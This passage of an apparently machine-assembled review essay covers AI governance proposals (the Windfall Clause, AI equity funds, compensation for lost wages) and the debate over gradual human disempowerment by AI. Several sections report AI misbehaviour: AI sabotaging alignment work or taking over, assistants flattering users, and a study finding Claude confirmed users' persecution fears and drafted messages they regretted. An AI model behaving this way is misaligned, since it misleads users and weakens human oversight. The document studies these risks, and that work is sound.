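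The paper also suggests remedies at each stage. Governments could restrict automation in some important roles until the systems had proved trustworthy, much as they require trials for new drugs. They could require a person to approve certain decisions, as a 2023 US Senate bill proposed for the launch of nuclear weapons. If an AI system in a powerful role did harm, an agency could remove it, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. Bernardi and colleagues present these remedies as illustrations of their framework and make no claims about their merits or how likely the danger is.

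That caution limits how far the paper can count as work on structural risk. Its nine final recommendations include better measurement of risks, public education, incident reporting and money for adaptation. These are useful for many dangers, but none is specifically about keeping people in positions of influence. The analysis of the mechanism takes up less than a page, and others would have to develop and test the remedies. GovAI's plans for 2026 include work on society's ability to handle harm from AI, which continues the paper's general approach, but the part about human decision-makers has not become a programme of its own.

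Some of the proposals would still help in the hypothetical case. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that companies could be required to report aggregate figures on how customers use their AI, which might reveal that thousands of firms were automating the same jobs. They also warn that major labour market disruption could be harder to deal with late than early. None of the other instruments would provide that early warning.

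The restrictions on automation have a more basic limit, because a rule that keeps people in charge until AI has proved trustworthy expires once it has. That is sensible if the danger is bad decisions. But a reliable system threatens people's bargaining power more than an unreliable one, because employers and governments can depend on it completely. Bernardi and colleagues mention one remedy that doesn't rely on AI making mistakes. Giving people who lose their jobs more in compensation than they used to earn would leave them better off, "at least financially".

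## Proposals to share the economic gains from AI

Governance researchers were working on financial compensation well before Bernardi and colleagues mentioned it. In 2019 a GovAI team designed a way for AI companies to fund it. The economist Anton Korinek, who later led GovAI's work on the economics of AI, had already begun to study when compensation is possible. The field has examined lost income more closely than any other part of the influence strand, and has the most detailed remedies for it.

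### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that no firm could earn without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. Companies have to make the promise before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits, while its expected cost is still low. Dafoe, one of the six authors, had already suggested in his 2018 agenda that people agree before the winners are known.

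The payment works like an income tax, except that the brackets depend on the firm's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm makes a profit of $2 trillion in a year when gross world product is $100 trillion. Under the clause, it owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1 per cent of the next $900 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $1 trillion. The total is $209 billion, or about a tenth of its profit. Divided equally, that is about $25 each for 8.2 billion people, or about $4,200 each for 50 million displaced workers. The clause could therefore pay for a safety net for a limited group, but it could not replace wages across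 the world unless profits were far larger.

Few companies of any kind have reached the lowest paying bracket. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned about $161 billion in 2022 and would have owed about $0.6 billion, based on a gross world product of roughly $100 trillion that year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion and its adjusted operating income was $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Doubled to cover a full year, that income is about 3 per cent of the profit at which payments would start.

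Directors of an American company must act in its interest, so O'Keefe and colleagues had to explain why directors could lawfully give so much away. Courts allow directors wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what the directors could have expected when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was reasonable at the time because such an outcome was very unlikely.

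In the paper's example, a firm has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Earning that much would oblige it to pay $488 billion annually. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in today's money at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (Discounting at exactly 10 per cent, the approximate rate they name, gives a figure closer to $1 billion.) If the chance of success were 20 per cent, the expected cost would be twenty times as high. The legal argument is therefore strongest for companies that sign early, and weakens as a windfall becomes more plausible.

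O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxing the windfall might be better overall, since elected governments would then decide how to spend it. But they argued that individual firms could adopt the clause without waiting for a political majority. It could also send money across borders, which most taxes don't do. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly describes the clause as a middle way for cases where taxation might not be enough to deal with monopoly profits.

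Evasion is a harder problem, because a company has some freedom in how it reports profit. Anthropic reported a positive adjusted operating income for one half-year, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* cites a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period. Such a gap can be legitimate, but a contract that specified only "profit" would leave room for dispute over which figure counted. O'Keefe and colleagues thought careful drafting could solve part of this, but admitted that the clause alone could not stop a firm determined to break its commitment.

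### When the winners can compensate the losers

The clause assumes that AI will produce enough new wealth to compensate the people it harms. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, examined that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). If a technology raises total output after costs, the winners gain more than the losers lose, so a suitable transfer could leave everybody better off. Without a transfer, workers can end up worse off, because innovators keep part of the gain and the technology changes wages and other prices.

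A small textbook model, with numbers that are not from Korinek and Stiglitz, shows how this happens. Output is *Y* = *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is capital such as buildings and land, and *L* is labour done by people and by machines that can replace them exactly. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. If *K* is fixed, adding machines raises output but lowers the wage, because labour becomes more abundant. The table sets output without machines at 100 and leaves out the cost of building them.

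| Machine workers per human | Output | Human wages | Share of owners' income needed to restore wages | Output lost if all humans stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67 | – | 100% |
| 1 | 159 | 53 | 13% | 37% |
| 10 | 495 | 30 | 8% | 6% |

With one machine per person, workers lose 14 and owners gain 73. With ten machines per person, workers lose more than half their wages, but making up the loss takes a smaller share of what the owners receive. On income alone, compensating workers therefore gets easier as automation advances.

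Korinek and Stiglitz showed that the effect on wages depends largely on the supply of inputs other than labour. If investors can build more capital, wages recover over time. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, its owners may collect the gains and wages can stay low. A government could then tax land without reducing its supply and use the money to compensate workers. Shortening patents would also pass on part of the innovators' gains. Such transfers are much harder when the losers live in one country and the winners in another, which is one reason a clause that pays out internationally is attractive.

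In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz considered encouraging inventions that make workers more valuable instead of replacing them. This is most useful when welfare systems work badly. As technology lowers the value of labour, the case for such steering grows stronger at first but weakens beyond some point, and the best policy moves towards redistribution.

Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) then asked when that point might come, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They treat work as a set of tasks of differing complexity, which machines take over starting with the simplest. Wages depend on a race between automation, which makes labour less scarce, and investment, which makes it more productive. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise indefinitely. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they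 can start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment. The model doesn't establish which of these cases is the real one, but it shows that wages could rise for several years and still collapse later.

### Income without bargaining power

The last column of the table shows that people would also lose leverage. Before the machines arrive, a general strike would stop all production, but with ten machines per person the owners would lose only 6 per cent of output. That figure would stay the same if a transfer fully restored people's incomes, or if further investment increased capital in step with labour until wages were back at 67.

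The ability to strike is only a rough measure of people's influence, since they can also vote, sue, protest or refuse to serve in the army. But employers and governments have often agreed to share income partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI ends that need, compensation gets cheaper to provide just as its recipients have less power to insist on it. Korinek and Stiglitz's shift from steering to redistribution would come when labour is worth little, and so when workers are least able to defend the payments. Their calculation of income omits this drawback.

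O'Keefe and colleagues came close to this problem but mostly treated popular pressure as a danger. They hoped that windfall payments would reduce "popular political pressure for drastic responses to the new economic conditions". They reasonably feared unrest that could destroy prosperity, but popular pressure is also one of the few ways people could defend the payments once their work no longer mattered. The paper relies instead on a binding contract to secure the payments. It says that whoever distributes the money should be accountable and seen as legitimate, but leaves open who would choose the distributors and who could take a defaulting company to court.

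Korinek's other writing also recognises that employment has political value. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), he and Megan Juelfs argued that a planner might encourage people to keep working if work supports political stability, even when machines could do the job better. His *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) lists social and political stability separately from income distribution. His essay with Stephanie Bell for the *Journal of Democracy* goes furthest, because it treats the economic damage from AI as a danger to democracy. These works identify and partly explain the connection between income and political power, but they do not model whether a government would keep up transfers to citizens whose work it no longer needed.

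*Democratising AI* treats sharing the profits from AI and sharing decisions about it as separate meanings of "democratising". The paper describes profit-sharing as a way to ease job losses, narrow the gap between countries and pay people for the work that went into training data.

### Would owning a share solve it?

Broad ownership of capital is the best answer so far to the worry that transfers are insecure. Korinek and Juelfs named it as an alternative to benefits if wages fall. Shareholders don't have to ask for an income each year, because the law already treats it as theirs, and their shares may carry votes. Small shareholders also depend on the same courts and registers as rich ones, so a government that cancelled small holdings would frighten large shareholders too. This gives small shareholders some protection even if nobody needs their labour.

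In 2026 this idea entered mainstream politics. Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea* reported that OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI developers and in firms that use AI, and might pay the returns directly to citizens. Futurism objected that people's welfare would then depend on how well the technology industry did. OpenAI has also reportedly discussed donating 1 to 5 per cent of its equity to the US government, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Finance.ua's *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа* described a version in which each leading American developer would give 5 per cent of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. It was unclear whether the other developers would agree.

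A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly the value investors put on Anthropic in November 2026, would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each of some 340 million Americans. Norway's oil fund, by comparison, holds more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. Several companies could contribute and their value could multiply, but at present prices each person's share would be closer to a small gift than to an income they could live on.

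Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake and, unlike OpenAI, wants it partly for control. He announced a bill that would take 50 per cent of the stock of the largest AI companies, both to share the wealth and to "block oligarch decisions that harm the American people" (quoted in Financial Express, *50% tax on AI companies?*). Few other proposals seek influence as well as income. However, the federal government would hold the shares, so citizens would have a say only as long as they could control the government. A government that no longer depended on its citizens would be more dangerous if it owned half of the largest AI companies. The British think tank IPPR (2026) warned that AI could concentrate power and, in the same report, called for a sovereign AI fund, but whether such a fund would spread power depends on who directs it.

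Companies can also separate ownership from votes. Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of shares. The seven founders hold a class with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no economic rights, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board through another class with no economic rights. Public investors get one vote per share and a claim on the profits, but NDTV Profit notes that their control is not proportionate to their investment. Anthropic says it chose this structure to protect its mission from commercial pressure. But under such an arrangement, a citizen could own part of an AI company and have almost no influence over it.

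Ownership also depends on institutions that people must maintain. A government can leave every share in private hands and still tax away the returns or let a company dilute small shareholders. Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to the full amount unless the legislature voted for it. The next governor campaigned on restoring it, so the dividend is secure mostly because politicians fear voters. Giving shares to individuals would avoid relying on one public fund, but many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the 1990s, and a small group bought up much of the economy.

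Broad ownership still has some value despite this objection, because taking away an established asset requires a visible act that people can oppose, whereas a government can let a benefit shrink quietly. But ownership seems to delay people's loss of influence more than prevent it, unless they also keep control over the courts and legislatures that protect what they own. A state that draws its income from a fund may even need its taxpayers less than before.

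### What companies have promised

No AI company is known to have signed the Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest, before the paper appeared. When it set up its commercial arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent, much like a windfall clause with a top rate of 100 per cent. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring. Jacobs reported in *OpenAI's next big project might be Wall Street* that the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake and a right to more shares if the company meets certain milestones. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, had valued the planned stake at more than $100 billion. The foundation is much richer today than it would have been under the cap, but it would receive a far smaller share of the profits if OpenAI became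 enormously successful, which is the case the Windfall Clause was meant to cover.

Anthropic's plan of October 2026 has a rising scale somewhat like the clause's. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, and a further 2 per cent, at the board's discretion, for every 50 per cent rise in its value above a baseline. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* that Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund. The wording also leaves unclear how each 50 per cent rise is measured. If each step is 50 per cent on top of the last, a company worth ten times its baseline would have passed five full steps, and the fund could hold 15 per cent of the shares. If each step is half the original baseline, it would have passed eighteen, and the fund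 could hold 41 per cent.

The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic can decide how the money helps the public. It mentions large donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, said the announcement was more a statement of future intentions than a present action. The experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought the company had wide leeway to judge its own public benefit. A windfall contract with outside enforcement would give Anthropic much less leeway.

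### Research programmes and the Windfall Trust

AI companies have also begun to fund research on the economy. In 2025, Anthropic launched an Economic Index in February, based on how people use its Claude models, and a grant programme in June. It planned to award 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*), so the grants could cost at most $2.5 million. The company has since promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the economy. OpenAI's non-profit opened a $50 million round of grants for community groups in 2025, with economic opportunity as one of three themes. These figures are what the companies say they will spend, and they don't yet show that anyone has become more economically secure.

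The companies' published findings are mostly about usage. For instance, OpenAI analysed how much individuals, businesses and its own staff used its systems, and found that more senior and more intensive users mostly relied on its coding agent. Such data can show early which tasks people hand over to AI, and few outsiders could collect them. But the companies choose what to release, and usage data cannot show whether workers can still bargain over pay.

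The Windfall Trust, an independent organisation, works on the policy response. IFOW's *Windfall Policy Atlas* describes the Trust's main product, a collection of old and new ideas that includes worker retraining and universal basic capital. In *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, the Trust wrote that governments had no clear plan for large-scale economic disruption, and that it planned to release tools for assessing scenarios and designing responses. It also publishes a digest of other people's research every two weeks. The Trust's *Brief #13*, for example, covers an estimate that AI firms' investment plans imply a GDP 5 to 58 percentage points higher by 2030, and recommends the lowest figure as the most useful for decisions. This work is helpful to officials, but collecting proposals comes before testing them.

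Anthropic has proposed a sequence of policies, summarised in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. Capital accounts and wage insurance would start now. Unemployment benefits would increase if unemployment reached recession levels. Payments resembling a basic income, funded by new taxes, would begin only if unemployment rose to unprecedented levels. Waiting avoids heavy spending on a crisis that may never happen. But it also postpones the largest transfers until workers have the least power to demand them, a delay the Windfall Clause was meant to avoid. Of these policies, only the capital accounts would give people an asset of their own while employers still need their work.

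## The argument that humans could lose influence gradually

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025) argued that people could permanently lose their influence through a series of ordinary improvements in AI, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument starts from the observation that employers and governments treat people well partly because they need them, and it ends with the possible extinction of humanity. They wrote the paper for ICML, a large machine learning conference. A longer version, *Gradual Disempowerment*, had appeared in January 2025 and gave the hypothesis its name.

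### How institutions could stop needing people

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions, such as economies and states, have roughly served human interests. In *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide to the problem for people choosing careers, 80,000 Hours accepts that institutions also wage wars and pollute, but points out that the human population has grown and that people have become richer and live longer.

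People have some explicit control over institutions, such as through voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues argued that institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because economies, states and cultures require human participation.

| What institutions need from people | Influence this gives people | What could replace it |
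|---|---|---|
| Labour | They can bargain, strike or leave | AI workers and managers |
| Taxes | Governments have a reason to keep them productive and to consult them | Taxes on AI profits |
| Votes and consent | They can remove leaders or refuse to obey | Elections may continue while AI systems draft laws and run services |
| Attention and creative work | They decide which ideas spread | AI-made media and companions |

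AI then becomes a cheaper or better source of what people used to supply. This can happen without anyone wanting to exclude people. Firms and ministries that switch to AI gain an advantage and eventually displace those that refuse. As in the earlier model of wages, a strike then does much less damage to production.

Once an institution no longer needs people, it can lose its incentive to serve them. A company still pursues profit, but its profit no longer depends on healthy, educated or contented workers. The first users of AI may not notice any loss of influence. In the scenario that 80,000 Hours describes, a financial firm beats its rivals with AI traders, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. Later in the scenario, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials discover that they don't understand the systems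 behind public services well enough to change them.

Losses in one area also make losses elsewhere harder to repair. Suppose voters demand a law to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they weaken the law, they automate more and have more to spend next time. Kulveit and colleagues thought this process could become effectively irreversible. They added that people need a large share of the world's resources to live well, so institutions with no reason to care about people might eventually leave them too little to survive.

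A sceptic could deny any of these steps, so the argument meets the test of analysing a mechanism. The early steps have the most support, since employers plainly concede more to workers they cannot replace. But no society has ever been able to do without its people, so the final steps rest on reasoning alone. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the first step. If institutions already serve people less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume, society may be too poor at recognising such failures to correct new ones.

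### Oil money and the intelligence curse

The closest existing cases are countries that depend on oil income. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy called Iran and similar countries "rentier states" because their governments received much of their income from foreign payments for oil. Political scientists later argued that a ruler who doesn't need to tax citizens has less reason to grant them representation, and can afford to buy off or police opponents. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argued that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented.

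Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series named after the "resource curse" of oil economies. They argued that once AI does most valuable work, governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. A state has an economic incentive to fund schools and hospitals while educated, healthy workers produce its wealth, but if data centres produce that wealth, the incentive is to fund power stations. In their account, most people lose and whoever owns or controls the AI wins. Kulveit and colleagues thought the winners could lose control too.

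The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that relying more on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. These results suggest that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they predate it, which is some comfort for today's democracies.

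Oil is a weak test in one important respect, because it replaces taxpayers but not workers or soldiers. Norway's government still needs Norwegian nurses, engineers and police officers, and even a Gulf monarchy needs officers who will obey. AI could remove several of these needs at once. Pensioners are a better counterexample. They neither work nor fight, but many democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. Votes can therefore protect people whose work nobody needs, at least while elections decide who governs and many other voters expect to grow old themselves.

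### Earlier versions and their authors

The argument has several predecessors. In the first part of *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano described a world in which machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure than what they want. A police force might reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and an investment manager might increase a client's wealth on paper while the client loses control of it. As these systems take over more decisions, people gradually lose the ability to correct society's course. Critch's 2021 Production Web story added competition between automated firms, which gives each firm a reason to remove its human checks.

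In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" existential risk, which comes from one overwhelming event such as an AI takeover, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some shock brings it down. Her example of accumulative risk combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and the erosion of rights. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats her scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues as two examples of one gradual approach. But Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas in gradual disempowerment institutions could keep working very efficiently while serving people less and less.

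Most of these authors came from computer science or technical safety research. The Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS), at Charles University in Prague, led the 2025 paper. David Duvenaud and David Krueger were machine learning academics in Toronto and Montreal. Nora Ammann worked at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and Deger Turan ran the forecasting site Metaculus. None of the six authors worked for GovAI or CSET. Governance researchers had already raised parts of the idea, but technical researchers combined them into one argument. Dafoe's 2018 agenda had warned of value erosion, and GovAI had published Assadi's "Will Humanity Choose Its Future?"

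Kulveit and colleagues thought earlier research had neglected the subject. They wrote that concerns about misuse and abrupt, harmful action by misaligned AI had motivated most work on existential risk from AI, including governance work on how to test for autonomy, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Because they were presenting a new danger, they had an interest in describing earlier work as narrow, and their description omits research on arms races and wages. It is accurate, however, about frontier regulation and company safety policies.

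### Would a trustworthy adviser prevent it?

The objection that safety researchers pressed hardest assumes that single-single alignment succeeds and that the resulting AI systems are also wise. A director or politician about to give up power could then ask an AI adviser what would follow, get a truthful answer, and choose something else out of self-interest. Christiano had made a similar point to Critch in 2021. In the online discussion of the 2025 paper, one critic argued that people would not even need to keep making decisions, since shareholders could let AI run the whole company as long as it reported to them honestly and they could still replace it and spend the profits.

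Defenders of the paper replied that this overestimates how freely powerful people act. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they nominally lead, because those who stop lose their positions. An adviser may also be unable to help with the problem it identifies. It might tell citizens that they can keep their influence only by reforming the government, but refuse to help them because the government oversees the adviser.

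Another reply uses a simple model of two rival teams of people and AI. Team A asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same, on the condition that its human members stay in charge. The condition can only reduce Team B's options, so Team A should pull ahead, even though its members may end up with no control. The critic's question of why only one team should survive is important. Suppose the teams start equal and the condition reduces Team B's strength relative to Team A by 2 per cent each year. After 35 years, Team B still has about a third of their combined strength. If the reduction is 10 per cent a year, it has about 2 per cent. Nobody knows how large the reduction would really be, and the rivals might also agree to keep people in charge if they could verify that the others were doing so.

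Advice itself can create dependence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who repeatedly consults an AI and measures the loss as

*Dis*ₜ = *V*(alone) − E[*V*ₜ].

*V*(alone) is what the person could have achieved at the start with no adviser. E[*V*ₜ] is the expected value of what happens from time *t* onward, judged by the person's original goals. The loss is the difference between them, so if they are 10 and 7, the person has lost 3. Under the model's assumptions, the more influence the adviser gains, the less people can achieve with a plan that ignores its messages, even if their goals never change. A benevolent adviser reduces the measured loss, so the model does not imply that good advice is harmful overall. But in the model, people may be less able to act on a warning by the time they receive it.

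Good advice for one person can also harm somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an AI assistant helping one person while a bystander shared the same environment. When the assistant could intervene directly, and it worked out the user's goal and pursued it, the bystander lost power in 96 per cent of the generated settings. When it aimed at empowerment instead, the bystander lost power in 27 per cent. Greater capability did not always make the problem worse. The simulated worlds were very simple, so the percentages can't be applied to real offices or governments. But the simulations illustrate why an assistant can serve its user perfectly without protecting the people affected by the user's plans.

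The adviser objection is therefore convincing when applied to people who have power, know what to ask and can easily act on the answer. It is much weaker when applied to an office worker or a voter. A truthful AI could tell them that they were losing influence, but knowing this would not give them a way to get it back.

### Everyone, or almost everyone?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes the objection further, arguing that even if wages disappear, people will still own companies and other assets and receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs could push those wages down, or governments could tax them. People with money will continue to decide what culture to pay for. AI may exploit some consumers, but others will see them doing badly and copy people who are flourishing. And it is hard to see how a few dozen political and business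 leaders, with honest superintelligent assistants, would compete so fiercely that they all lost control.

On this view, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people with extreme power. The essay, presented as very rough notes, offers a personal guess that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful technical alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by contrast, treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers align AI with its users, and argues that humans would probably not survive it for long.

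The point about ownership is a serious problem for the claim that all humans would lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues need to explain how humans would lose ownership of their assets, or why owners would lose real control over them, and competition between owners would not obviously cause either. But even if the objection is right, people who own little could lose their economic and political influence without anyone setting out to seize power, because elites let markets and competition take their course. That would be a severe loss within the influence strand, even if a thousand people remained very powerful.

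The same essay also describes a scenario in which everyone loses. About twenty leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, and their AI systems are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. Firms that tolerate these flaws grow faster. People then adopt beliefs that justify their behavior, for example that an AI's own preferences matter, or that nobody needs to care about events twenty years away. They choose assistants that play down the danger. Careful people keep some of their money but become a shrinking minority.

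This scenario depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years. The essay argues that this is unlikely, because millions of fast AI systems would be working on alignment. They might be aligned enough to make steady progress, or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. There seems to be little room between these outcomes if each advance in alignment makes the next one easier. There would be more room if customers preferred flattering systems, because developers would then have little reason to use better alignment methods.

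The essay also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned system might govern better. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a society managed by benevolent AI could look like a utopia. Much depends on whether people could take the decisions back. If they could, they would have delegated power and would keep some influence over how AI used it. Otherwise, their welfare would depend on the system staying benevolent.

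### Waiting for the problem, and fighting back

Some sceptics accept the danger but would work on it later. A sudden coup or AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late to stop, so researchers have to prepare in advance. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow decline would give people time to study the problem as it developed, probably with help from much better AI. This is a reasonable argument against writing detailed laws now for an economy nobody yet understands.

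The case for waiting is less convincing when applied to detection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control could go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. Moon and Boudreaux's RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), adds that past some threshold, people might no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to reclaim decisions. For example, a tax office that has employed no human assessors for twenty years cannot quickly return to human assessment, even if every voter wants it. Waiting is safe only if someone is monitoring for that threshold, starting early enough to establish a baseline.

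Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people would resist losing influence. In his view, gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that slows or reverses it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly over AI. Highly skilled professionals who lose their jobs may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

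Jedlička also doubts that the decline would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger employment protection than the United States, and China's government can control AI deployment more tightly. Early choices, such as whether to release models openly, can send countries down different paths. He therefore expects branches, reversals and sudden breaks. He suggests that fear of advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

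This criticism identifies a real gap. Kulveit and colleagues explain why each institution would replace people, but say much less about how millions of people would react. According to Jedlička, they discuss revolt only briefly and assume that AI-assisted security forces would contain it. Their theory needs a better account of conflict because it predicts a global and permanent outcome.

Jedlička's examples also show the limits of resistance. He notes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after striking for nearly five months, but only because studios still needed writers. If studios could have made the same programmes without them, the strike would have done the studios little harm. Protest is therefore most likely to succeed early in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Whether people use that period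 to secure permanent protections depends on politics, and neither side can settle it from theory.

### Papers that extend the argument

Researchers organised around the idea quickly. 80,000 Hours had published Cody Fenwick's (2025) profile of it by April 2025. Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit then held a workshop on what society might look like after artificial general intelligence (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). It took place on 14 July with support from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, according to the institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy spoke there on whether good values can survive competition.

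A second meeting followed in San Diego that December. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists GovAI's Korinek on the draft programme. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announces a third for May 2026 in Berkeley, with political economy among its main themes. Three meetings in less than a year show continuing interest and bring in some people from governance, but they are not a research programme with permanent staff.

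80,000 Hours still treats gradual disempowerment as an immature subject. It marks its profile "exploratory", says that it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are, and recommends research above all. It lists gradual disempowerment among "emerging priorities" and extreme power concentration as a "core problem". The profile gives no estimate of how many people work on gradual disempowerment. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, and the number for many other risks in the tens. The lower figure fits what is known about gradual disempowerment, but it isn't a count of the people who study it.

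The profile lists ACS, Forethought Research, Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities as suggested organisations for relevant research. The last two belong to the AI governance community described earlier, Coefficient Giving as a funder and Rethink Priorities as the organisation that conducted a survey. The profile does not list GovAI or CSET.

Much of the later literature refines the idea or applies it to a new setting. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares it with a 2024 account by Bales. Bales distinguished domination, where AI exercises power over people, from incapacitation, where people can no longer get what they want, and disenfranchisement, where AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. The 2026 paper on military AI applies gradual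 disempowerment to armed forces, but says the concept still needs a clear formal definition even in that setting.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the political part. Sahoo, a fellow in an AI safety training programme at Cambridge, argues that AI systems which amplify attention-grabbing crises will draw money and experts away from prevention. Governments would then lose the staff who could challenge AI recommendations, and the values built into the systems at the start would become hard to change. In his simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Adding registers for contesting decisions and a minimum level of attention to high-impact problems delays this to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo chose the equations that produce these dates and did not fit them to any government's record, so the simulation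 shows that his assumptions lead to his conclusion but does not predict when it might happen.

### Papers that measure something

The largest empirical study is about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using software that summarises conversations without showing them to researchers. Two of the four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also worked on the 2025 paper, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

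Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgments that are not truly their own, or act against their values. They looked for conversations with Claude that could cause this. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' fears of persecution. In others, it wrote out full romantic messages and told users when to send them. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one cluster of conversations included the phrase "it wasn't me".

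Moderate or severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more positively than average. These ratings count against the adviser objection. If people like an assistant that confirms their beliefs or takes over their decisions, a company that trains on ratings has little commercial reason to offer one that warns them against relying on it.

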